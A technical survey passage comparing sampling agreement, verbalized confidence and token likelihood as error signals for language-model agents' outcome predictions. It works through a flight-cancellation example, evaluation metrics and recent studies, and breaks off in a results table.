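# Sampling disagreement, verbalized confidence and token likelihood as error signals for agents' outcome predictions

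## What is being predicted, and three ways to score confidence in it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as a search, a database query or a change to a customer's account, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. Most actions are tool calls, which consist of a function name and its arguments. Some agents also write an outcome prediction before a call runs, stating what they expect it to return or change. A wrong prediction does harm when the agent, or the person supervising it, relies on it without checking. Researchers use three kinds of confidence score to flag output that is likely to be wrong: how much repeated samples from the model agree, what probability of being right the model states when asked, and how probable the model's own tokens (words or pieces of words) were.

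Suppose an agent is about to cancel a flight booking at a customer's request. It has prepared the cancellation call, including the booking number, and predicts "refund issued". How much trust that prediction deserves depends on which confidence score one uses, as the numbers below will show, and on what "right" means. Studies of agents often merge three meanings of "right".

### The consequence, the call and the task

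The predicted consequence is right if the booking system issues a refund. The call is right if cancelling this booking with these arguments was the correct action. The task succeeds if the customer gets what they came for.

An accurate prediction, a correct call and a successful task don't always occur together. Suppose the fare is non-refundable. The prediction of a refund was wrong, but the call may have been correct, since the customer asked for a cancellation and the airline's policy allowed one. Whether the task succeeded depends on whether the customer wanted to cancel even without a refund. If the customer instead has two bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one, but a refund arrives, the prediction is right even though the call was a mistake.

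Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) test predicted consequences in *MLE-World*. They fine-tuned a small language model to read a machine-learning program and predict, without running it, what the terminal would print (an error trace, a training log, a validation score), then compared the predictions with real runs. Even with real runs to compare against, they needed several rules for judging whether a prediction was right: an exact match for the type of error, another model's judgment for the text of the output, and a margin of 5% for the validation score.

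Most published comparisons on agents instead test error signals for a single call or for the whole task. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) labels each tool call correct or incorrect and trains a classifier on the model's internal activations to predict the label. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) also scores calls before they run, and one of its baselines is agreement on the function name and parameters over three attempts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares 27 methods on where an agent clicks on a screen. At the task level, Bouchard and Chauhan's *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) scores trajectories (full runs of actions and returned observations) against a pass-or-fail mark for the finished job, on simulated customer-service and function-calling tasks. *From Sequence to Structure*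 (2026) also uses trajectories and adds terminal work and open-domain problem solving to the customer-service tasks.

There is a formal way to see what these comparisons leave out. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, split each turn of a trajectory into an action $A_i$, which the model generates, and an observation $O_i$, which comes back from a tool or a user. With $E_i$ for the state of the environment after turn $i$, the uncertainty of the whole run is the uncertainty of the opening request plus a sum over turns:

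$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,U(A_i \mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i,E_i)\,\big]$$

An outcome prediction is a guess at $O_i$ (or at the change to $E_i$), but Oh and colleagues average only the action terms in their own pilot measurements, and Bouchard and Chauhan explicitly set observation uncertainty aside. The observation term is also not quite the right quantity for the booking. In this formulation, $E_i$ includes the company's database, which the agent can see only through tool calls. If the database fixes the fare rule, the refund outcome is already determined and the observation term is zero, even though an agent that never looked up the fare is still guessing.

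Multiplying the confidence in each step also does not reliably give the right confidence for the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, where a task needs two steps that each succeed half the time. A confidence of 0.5 is exactly right for each step, and the product is 0.25. But the task succeeds half the time if the steps always succeed or fail together, and never if exactly one of them succeeds on each attempt. The example assumes that an agent cannot repair a failed step later. Many agents can, which further weakens the link between step success and task success. A result about one prediction target is therefore at best indirect evidence about another.

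### Agreement among samples

To measure sampling agreement, one runs the model $m$ times on the same input with some randomness in its choice of tokens (the "temperature" setting controls how much) and counts how many samples match the prediction $\hat{o}$:

$$a(\hat{o}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\,o_j \equiv \hat{o}\,]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the booking case, if 7 of 10 samples read "refund issued" and 3 read "fare not refundable", agreement is 0.7 and sampling disagreement, its complement, is 0.3.

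The number of samples limits how finely a score based on counting matches can vary. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, draw ten answers per question in their main experiments. Bouchard and Chauhan compare one reference run with three resampled ones, so their scores that count plain matches can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There is good reason to use few samples in their setting, because each one is another complete attempt at the task. Sampling an outcome prediction takes much less compute, because the model writes a short text ten times and nothing runs.

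A related measure is the entropy of the samples. If the distinct outcomes have shares $p_1,\dots,p_K$, then

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when all samples agree and grows as they spread out. For the booking it is 0.61, close to the 0.69 of an even split between two outcomes. Unlike agreement, entropy describes the situation as a whole and does not depend on which outcome the agent predicts. Had the agent predicted "fare not refundable", its agreement would have been 0.3, but the entropy would still have been 0.61. This difference matters when deciding whether to trust a particular prediction.

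Both measures need a rule for when two samples count as the same outcome. "Refund issued" and "the customer gets the money back" should count as the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group answers by two-way entailment, using a smaller classifier model to check whether each answer follows from the other, given the question. They then add up the probabilities of the wordings in each group. In their example, a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, so the entropy is 0.94 over wordings but 0.33 over meanings. The classifier was right on 92.7% and 95.5% of hand-labelled answers from two question sets. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that simply counting the samples in each group works about as well, which helps when a model's probabilities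 are hidden. They also show a grouping error, in which "1 October 1998" and "1998" were put in separate groups although the question hardly called for the day. Grouping is harder for actions because, as Lin and colleagues point out, whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task. "Refund issued" and "travel credit issued" may be near enough for the airline's records but are different outcomes for a customer who needs the cash.

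### Token likelihood

A language model assigns a probability to each token it produces, given everything before it. Multiply these over a text of $L$ tokens and the result is the sequence probability; take the $L$-th root and it becomes the length-normalized form, an average (the geometric mean) per token:

$$\mathrm{SP} = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j \qquad\qquad \mathrm{LNSP} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Big)^{1/L}$$

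Suppose "refund issued" is two tokens long, with probabilities 0.72 and 0.98. The sequence probability is 0.71 and the length-normalized score is 0.84. If the model instead writes "refund issued to the original card" and gives each of the four extra tokens probability 0.9, the sequence probability drops to 0.46 and the length-normalized score rises to 0.88, even though the model is just as sure about the refund as before.

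Kuhn and colleagues observe that normalizing for length amounts to assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length, which is only sometimes roughly true, and that the practice has little theoretical backing despite its empirical success. Normalizing also turns the sequence probability, which is the chance of the model producing exactly this text, into a score that is not the chance of anything in particular. There is therefore no reason to expect predictions with a normalized score of 0.84 to be right 84% of the time.

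A designer can avoid the length problem by choosing which tokens to score. Ko and colleagues' model begins every prediction with a single token for one of 82 error classes, including "no error", and its confidence is the highest probability among those classes. For the booking, one could force the prediction to begin with "refund" or "no refund" and use the probability at that point. Bouchard and Chauhan score only the tokens of the action itself, not any reasoning before it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that such choices change the measured confidence even for multiple-choice questions, so "token likelihood" in two studies may not be the same score.

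Token likelihood requires no extra computation where the probabilities are available, but often they aren't. Nan and colleagues had to leave it out of their comparison for GPT-4o, and Oh and colleagues say most of the frontier models used on hard agent benchmarks do not supply probabilities consistently.

Token likelihood and agreement between samples are closely related. At temperature 1, a model draws each token with exactly its assigned probability, so the expected share of samples with a given meaning equals the summed sequence probability of all the ways to word it. Ten samples give a rough estimate of that sum, and the likelihood of one wording is exactly one of its terms.

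### Asking the model

Verbalized confidence is a probability the model writes in its answer. Nan and colleagues give a typical prompt, which asks the model how certain it is on a scale from 0% to 100%. Bouchard and Chauhan ask for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the run succeeded and the probability that this verdict is correct, so a "no" with probability 0.8 counts as 0.2 confidence that the run succeeded. Suppose the booking agent answers 0.95. This method takes one short prompt and works with any model that can follow the instruction, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the number changes with the phrasing of the question.

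P(True) has features of both verbalized confidence and token likelihood, and causes some confusion in the literature. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show a model a question and its own proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability that the model gives to "True", so the model never has to write a number. For the booking, the prompt would contain the customer's request, the cancellation call and the words "refund issued".

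P(True) is computed from token probabilities, but studies classify it as self-assessment because the model takes its finished prediction as input and evaluates it. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the verdict "True", whereas token likelihood uses the probabilities of the words in the prediction as the model produced them. Bouchard and Chauhan group P(True) with verbalized confidence in a family they call reflexive, and Nan and colleagues cite Kadavath's work under verbalization. That grouping seems right, though the two scores can differ. For example, the same model could write 0.95 as its confidence and assign a probability of 0.8 to "True".

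Some variants of P(True) also use sampling. When Kadavath and colleagues asked the model for a verdict without worked examples in the prompt, its scores were typically near 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding worked examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers. Farquhar and colleagues use a version with both additions as their baseline. When a study includes sampled alternatives in the P(True) prompt, it therefore no longer cleanly compares self-assessment with sampling.

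For the booking, agreement is 0.7, sequence probability is 0.71 (0.84 after normalizing) and stated confidence is 0.95. Finding out which score is best requires many predictions with known results, because in this single case the stated confidence is closest to the truth if the refund arrives and furthest from it if the refund doesn't.

### How to tell whether a score works

All the usual measures are computed from two inputs for each case, a confidence score and a label for whether the prediction was right.

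AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three correct predictions scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones scored 0.7 and 0.3, the correct prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs. The exception is 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the model had stated 0.95 for all five, every pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Some papers report AUROC for detecting errors, using uncertainty as the score. The result is the same because both the score and the positive label are reversed.

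Calibration is a different property: of the predictions scored 0.8, 80% should be right. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases $n_b$ out of $n$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

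The choice of bins can change ECE substantially. With all five predictions in one bin, average confidence is 0.66 and accuracy is 0.6, so the error is 0.06. With each prediction in its own bin, the error is 0.34. Five cases are too few for ECE in practice, but Lin and colleagues report that binning choices can also change the ranking of methods in real comparisons.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

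$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and both poor ranking and poor calibration raise it. The table below gives the measures for the five predictions with their original scores and with three alternative sets of scores. In the "squeezed" row, each score $s$ becomes $0.9 + s/10$, so the order stays the same and all five fall between 0.93 and 0.99.

| Scores for the five predictions | AUROC | Average confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
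|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9, 0.8, 0.6 correct; 0.7, 0.3 wrong) | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Squeezed into 0.93–0.99 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 for every prediction | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 for every prediction | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The squeezed scores rank the predictions exactly as well as the originals but are badly overconfident. A constant score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the predictions were right, but it is useless for finding the wrong ones. A paper that reports only AUROC or only calibration error therefore measures either ranking or calibration, but not both.

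Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense hold that AUROC is less useful than calibration for deployment, since a score can rank predictions well even when its values are meaningless as probabilities. Whether this matters depends on how the threshold is set. In selective prediction, a system accepts predictions whose confidence passes a threshold and defers on the rest. Coverage is the share it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. With the original five scores, a threshold of 0.75 accepts two predictions, both correct. A threshold of 0.5 accepts four, one of them wrong, which gives 80% coverage at 25% risk. With the squeezed scores, all five predictions pass the 0.75 threshold, and 40% of them are wrong. But because the squeezed scores still rank the predictions well, anyone with labelled cases could raise the threshold to 0.975 and again accept only the two correct predictions.

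A threshold can instead be set from costs. Suppose wrongly promising the customer a refund costs ten times as much as looking up the fare rule. Accepting a prediction that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$ look-ups, so the look-up is worthwhile whenever $p$ is below 0.9. The agent goes ahead if it treats the stated 0.95 as $p$, but checks first if it uses the agreement of 0.7. This kind of rule is called a confidence gate. It accepts confident predictions and otherwise requires a check, a real execution or a human review. Ko and colleagues use one with separate thresholds for predicted successes and predicted crashes, because a program that crashes usually does so within seconds, while one that works has to train to the end.

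Papers often summarize selective prediction over all thresholds at once. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, plot the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system withholds more of the uncertain ones, and report the area under that curve. This area is useful for comparing methods, but a deployed agent has to use a single threshold that someone chose using earlier cases.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases someone used to choose or fit a score and the cases on which an agent later uses it. For example, if someone tunes a threshold on airline cancellations, distribution shift occurs when the agent starts to handle hotel bookings or when the airline rewrites its fare rules.

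## What each signal can and cannot detect in principle

Token likelihood and agreement between samples both depend on the probabilities a model assigns to possible outcomes, so neither can flag a wrong prediction that the model gives nearly all the probability. Verbalized confidence involves a further computation on the finished prediction and can in principle catch some of these errors, but in practice it is often too high.

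### How agreement estimates likelihood

Suppose the booking agent must predict with a single token, "refund" or "none", and the model gives "refund" probability $p$. At temperature 1, each sample is an independent draw, so the share of "refund" among $m$ samples has mean $p$ and standard error

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

If a model predicts "refund" with probability $p = 0.7$, the standard error of a sampled estimate of $p$ is about 0.26 for 3 samples and 0.14 for 10. Three samples will all be "refund" about a third of the time ($0.7^3 = 0.34$), so full agreement among three is weak evidence that the model is nearly certain. If the token probabilities are available, they give $p$ directly and sampling adds nothing.

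*The First Token Knows* (2026) supports this link for short factual questions, whose answers can be several tokens long. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, confidence computed from the first token of a single answer detected errors as well as, or slightly better than, agreement in meaning across sampled answers, and it required about one eleventh as much generation. The study did not test longer outputs or larger models.

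Sampling at a temperature below 1 also makes samples agree more often than the model's original probabilities imply. A temperature of 0.5, for example, in effect squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so a 0.7 chance of "refund" against a single alternative becomes 0.84.

More samples reduce only one kind of error. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split the expected squared error of an agreement score $a$ into two terms, with $y$ equal to 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong:

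$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-y)^2\big]=\frac{p(1-p)}{m}+(p-y)^2$$

The two terms are called estimation error and model error. If the agent predicts a refund at $p = 0.7$ and the fare turns out to be non-refundable, the estimation error is 0.021 with ten samples and the model error is 0.49. Taking a thousand samples would remove nearly all of the estimation error but would not reduce the model error.

### Different wordings and different reasoning

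Agreement and likelihood can give very different scores when an outcome has more than one wording. Suppose the model gives probability 0.2 to each of "refund issued", "refund processed", "money refunded", "customer refunded" and "fare not refundable". Sequence probability is the same for all five, so it doesn't distinguish the likely outcome from the unlikely one. The expected shares of samples are 0.8 for a refund and 0.2 for no refund, if the grouping rule treats the four refund wordings as equivalent. Length normalization doesn't fix the likelihood score, because it rescales each wording separately.

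Where token probabilities are available, Zhou and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the distinct sampled texts that lead to the same answer. In the example, the sum reaches exactly 0.8 once every refund wording has been sampled, but a small sample may miss some. After 10 samples, the root-mean-square error of the sum is 0.14, slightly worse than the 0.13 from counting. After 20 samples, it is 0.04, compared with 0.09 from counting. The advantage shrinks for long texts, because each one is so improbable that the samples cover little of the total probability.

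A model that reasons before it predicts creates another gap. The probability of an outcome $o$ given the input $x$ is then a sum over all the reasoning texts $r$ the model might have written:

$$p(o\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,r)$$

Suppose the booking agent's reasoning concludes that the fare is flexible in 70% of runs and that it is not in the other 30%, and that the model then gives a probability of 0.99 to the matching prediction. Repeated runs, each with fresh reasoning, would reveal this split, but the token likelihood of the final prediction alone would not, because it is 0.99 in both cases.

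The position paper *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss when one part of an agent passes a tool call to another. A near-tie between two actions can produce the same call as a confident choice, so the receiving component cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Shared false beliefs and random failures

Agreement cannot detect a mistake that every sample repeats. Suppose the airline used to refund cancellations automatically and now requires a separate refund request, but the model learned only the old rule. All ten samples predict "refund issued", so agreement is 1.0 even though the prediction is wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the estimation error is 0 and the model error is 1.

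Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors on trivia and science questions. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. As they moved to larger models in the Qwen and Llama families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. They then tested how well several scores separate correct answers from each kind of error in four models:

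| Score | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token likelihood | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

Semantic entropy (entropy over groups of samples with the same meaning) does poorly largely because of how Tan and colleagues selected the errors, since an answer that 15 samples repeat has almost no entropy by definition. The results for the other two scores are more informative. Token likelihood does little better than entropy on these errors, as expected, since both depend on the same probabilities. P(True) still has some ability to detect them, but that ability varies a lot between models and question sets.

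Sampling disagreement can look the same whether a tool fails at random or the model lacks knowledge. Suppose the booking system times out on 30% of calls and the model has this figure from the documentation. If its samples follow those odds, 7 of 10 predict "refund issued" and 3 predict "timeout". Agreement is 0.7, the same as for a model that is unsure of the fare rule. That score is accurate, because the prediction "refund issued" will be wrong 30% of the time, but the agent should respond differently in the two cases. It can resolve its uncertainty about the rule by looking up the fare, but no look-up can show whether the next call will time out. If the call does time out, a retry might help.

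The text of the samples can sometimes reveal why the model is uncertain. Nan and colleagues had a second model read ten answers to a question and judge whether they disagreed because the question was ambiguous or because the first model lacked knowledge. When they clarified the questions, disagreement fell sharply for those labelled ambiguous and changed little for those labelled as knowledge gaps. A random timeout differs from an ambiguous question, but the same approach could separate samples that disagree about the fare from samples that disagree about whether the call goes through. The agreement score alone cannot distinguish these cases, and Shi and colleagues criticize any single confidence number for the same reason.

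Sample frequencies also may not match the probabilities of the outcomes. When a model is asked for the most likely result, it may reason every time that success is more likely than a timeout and write "refund issued" in all ten samples. Agreement is then 1.0 for a prediction that fails 30% of the time. The same model could still state a confidence of 0.7 when asked.

### Verbalized confidence as a second prediction

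Asking for a confidence number gives the model a new task, which is to predict whether the outcome it just named will occur. All three signals can respond to evidence already in the prompt, such as an error message from an earlier call, but samples reflect this evidence only if it changes which outcome the model names. For example, a message that one call in three is failing may lower the stated confidence to 0.67 without changing the prediction from "refund issued". One can also ask for confidence again when new evidence arrives, whereas the token probabilities of the original prediction are fixed.

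How a model's stated confidence responds to evidence from tools may depend on the tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They measured its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three setups: without tools, with tools, and with tools after reinforcement learning. On a set of maths problems, confidence fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.89 for the trained agent, which could run code and see the results. That is still very high for answers that were all wrong. On factual questions that need several documents, confidence rose from 0.86 without tools to 0.97 for an agent trained to search. Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tools, since code gives definite feedback and search returns noisy text. The tasks also differed, so the tool may not be the only cause.

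Evidence that looks reassuring can also push confidence in the wrong direction. In one example from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a software fix's estimated chance of success rose from 72% before any coding to 78% midway, after a monitoring agent had read a plausible diagnosis. The coding agents in that study succeeded on only 22–35% of tasks, and all of them overestimated their success.

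Models also use very little of the confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on knowledge, maths and misconception questions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78–92% of its replies. Gemini stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Replies still bunched near the top when the scale started at 60, which suggests that the bunching comes partly from a habit of giving particular numbers. A 0–20 scale worked somewhat better than the 0–100 scale for every model.

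Such ties limit a confidence gate, because no threshold can separate two predictions that both scored 100. Dai and Wang nevertheless report AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, so the scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than chance. Their figures for Gemini are hard to reconcile, however. The model was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those where it stated 100. If one pools the questions, these rates allow an AUROC of at most 0.57, but the reported value is 0.79. Averaging over three question sets may explain part of the gap.

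Small models show more extreme failures. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that when every reply states maximum confidence, the order of the cases is lost and no later adjustment can recover it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst mismatches where accuracy was low and the model spread its probability over many first tokens but still stated high confidence. In one test, Gemma 3 4B was right 16% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.50 using token probabilities and 0.78 using stated confidence.

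### How models compute the number they state

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it, or forms an assessment while processing the answer and retrieves it later. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt gave the question, the model's answer and a line break, then asked for a confidence rating. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations (internal numerical states) at the line break can depend on the question and answer but not on the request.

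Kumaran and colleagues changed those activations and watched the rating:

- Adding a vector that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence cases raised or lowered the stated confidence.
- Corrupting the answer tokens drove confidence to the lowest level, and restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of it back.
- Replacing the line-break activations of a high-confidence case with those of a low-confidence case lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

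The same interventions had no such effect one token later. In another test, with a short prompt, Kumaran and colleagues blocked information from reaching the position where the model produces its rating. Blocking information from the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, while blocking it from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. These results suggest that the model retrieves a stored assessment, although the effects were partial and the researchers allow for other routes.

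The stored assessment also differs from token likelihood. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence can carry different information from token likelihood without being a better error signal. Average token log-probability was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71 for stated confidence.

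In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.74), and token likelihood did not (0.48). This shows that two of the model's self-assessments agree with each other, but not that they are accurate. The model still accepted 68% of its wrong answers.

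Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the activations tracked how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts (correlation 0.80). The direction that tracked stated confidence was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine below 0.04. They conclude that the activations contain information about the model's accuracy that the model doesn't use when stating confidence. The cosine alone doesn't prove this, because activations along perpendicular directions can still be correlated.

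Miao and Ungar's comparison of prompts gives a reason to request confidence in a separate call. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for accuracy and confidence were weakly aligned, with a cosine of 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. However, this result comes from a small base model that had not been trained as a chat assistant.

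Overconfidence may come from a fairly small part of a model. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied confidently wrong answers from two 3-billion-parameter models. They selected cases where replacing the wrong answer in the prompt with the true one sharply lowered confidence, and traced the difference in confidence to a small set of components in the middle and late layers. Adjusting these components cut Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error on one question set from 0.49 to 0.11. Better calibration does not by itself mean that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

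### When combining signals helps

Let $Y$ be 1 if a prediction is right, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two confidence scores for it. Adding $s_2$ to $s_1$ can help only if, for some predictions,

$$P(Y=1\mid s_1,s_2)\neq P(Y=1\mid s_1)$$

A second signal $s_2$ adds information to a first signal $s_1$ only if it separates right from wrong predictions that $s_1$ scores alike. For example, samples might agree fully on each of 200 predictions, of which 160 are right. If the model outputs a confidence of 0.95 for all 200, stated confidence adds nothing. If it outputs 0.95 for 150 of the right predictions and 15 of the wrong ones, and 0.6 for the rest, accuracy is 91% in the first group and 29% in the second. A confidence threshold between 0.6 and 0.95 can then flag the second group for checking.

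Combining two uncorrelated scores does not necessarily improve the ranking. For example, a random number is uncorrelated with agreement, and adding it would only make the ranking worse. For a one-token outcome, agreement adds nothing to the exact token probability, because the two differ only by sampling noise. Stated confidence is a more promising addition because it draws on a partly separate assessment.

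In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested a simple combination of stated confidence and agreement. They averaged the stated confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer, then averaged the result with the share of samples that gave that answer. On maths questions, this combined score reached an AUROC of 0.84 with two samples, higher than stated confidence alone (0.81) or agreement alone (0.79) reached with eight. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break. Whether it breaks them correctly depends on the cases, which is one reason weights fitted on one set of tools may fail on another.

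Combining signals from one model offers less protection against a false belief that its samples share, because its stated confidence may rest on the same belief. A different model may not hold that belief. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They trained one classifier on the answering model's activations and another on those of a second model reading the same answer. On question sets not used for training, adding the second classifier raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

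## Evidence from questions with a single answer, including combined scores

The claim that sampling agreement detects errors better than verbalized confidence comes from question answering, where a model gives one answer and researchers check it against a key. Recent comparisons support the claim when the model is simply asked once for a percentage. They contradict it for some multiple-choice questions, for at least one recent model, and when verbalized confidence is averaged over as many samples as the agreement score uses. Some combined scores detect errors better than either signal alone, but the same formula can help on one set of questions and hurt on another.

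### Where the claim comes from

By 2023, several groups were using disagreement among samples instead of stated confidence, which was usually too high. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. They had each model repeatedly rate its own answer from 0 to 5. They also measured how similar the answer was to others sampled from the same model, then checked how well each score correlated with answer quality.

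Agreement was clearly better on two sets of factual questions, with correlations of 0.47 against 0.16 and 0.39 against 0.22. It was slightly worse on requests for open-ended explanations (0.25 against 0.27) and on news summaries (0.16 against 0.19). One likely reason is that an article has many good summaries, so two samples can differ without either being wrong. So even in 2024, the evidence favoured agreement mainly for questions with a definite factual answer.

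### One small model on four question sets

In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.7. They used roughly 300 to 1,000 questions from each of four sets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a supplied passage), TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (school maths problems). To measure agreement, they sampled five answers to each question and averaged the similarity in meaning over every pair. They also tested CoCoA, which combines sequence probability with agreement and uses ten samples. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

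| Question set | Verbalized, one reply | Agreement, five samples | Sequence probability | CoCoA, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.646 | not reported | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.573 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | not reported | 0.838 | 0.786 |

On both datasets where Hobelsberger and colleagues report agreement, it was a better error signal than verbalized confidence but a worse one than token likelihood. The second result is expected, because agreement estimated the model's probabilities from only five samples. Averaging over pairs may also have hurt agreement, because the average, like entropy, does not depend on which answer the model gave.

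The scores in the table were applied to separately generated answers. On TriviaQA, the answers scored by agreement were right 51% of the time, compared with 61% for those scored by sequence probability. Part of the difference in AUROC may therefore come from the answers rather than from the scores.

Hobelsberger and colleagues also asked for a confidence number with each of five answers. With $c_i$ for the confidence stated in reply $i$, $y_i$ for its answer and $\tilde{y}$ for the majority answer, their combined score is

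$$\hat{C}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i=\tilde{y}]\,c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

This raised AUROC from 0.573 to 0.746 on SQuAD and from 0.548 to 0.736 on GSM8K. Most of the gain is probably due to agreement between samples rather than verbalized confidence, because the confidence stated in single replies averaged 98% on SQuAD and 99% on GSM8K. When every $c_i$ is nearly the same, the values cancel and the formula becomes the share of samples that gave the majority answer.

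The formula can also discard useful information, because it gives five matching answers a score of 1.0 even if each was stated with 20% confidence. On TriviaQA, where stated confidence averaged 68%, a single reply reached 0.700 and the five-reply version reached 0.690.

### Four models and 24 methods

Wang and Zhang (2026) ran a broader test in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. They compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output, which excludes token likelihood. They used 500 questions from each of four sets and, for repeated sampling, five samples at temperature 1. Three sets have free-form answers: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CoQA (questions within a conversation). The fourth, TruthfulQA, was in multiple-choice form.

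In the table below, each of the first four rows shows one model's AUROC averaged over the free-form sets, and the last row shows AUROC on TruthfulQA averaged over all four models. Semantic entropy is the agreement-based score in this comparison.

| Model or question set | Verbalized, one reply | Semantic entropy, five samples | Verbalized, averaged over five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
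| Qwen3-30B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| TruthfulQA, all models | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

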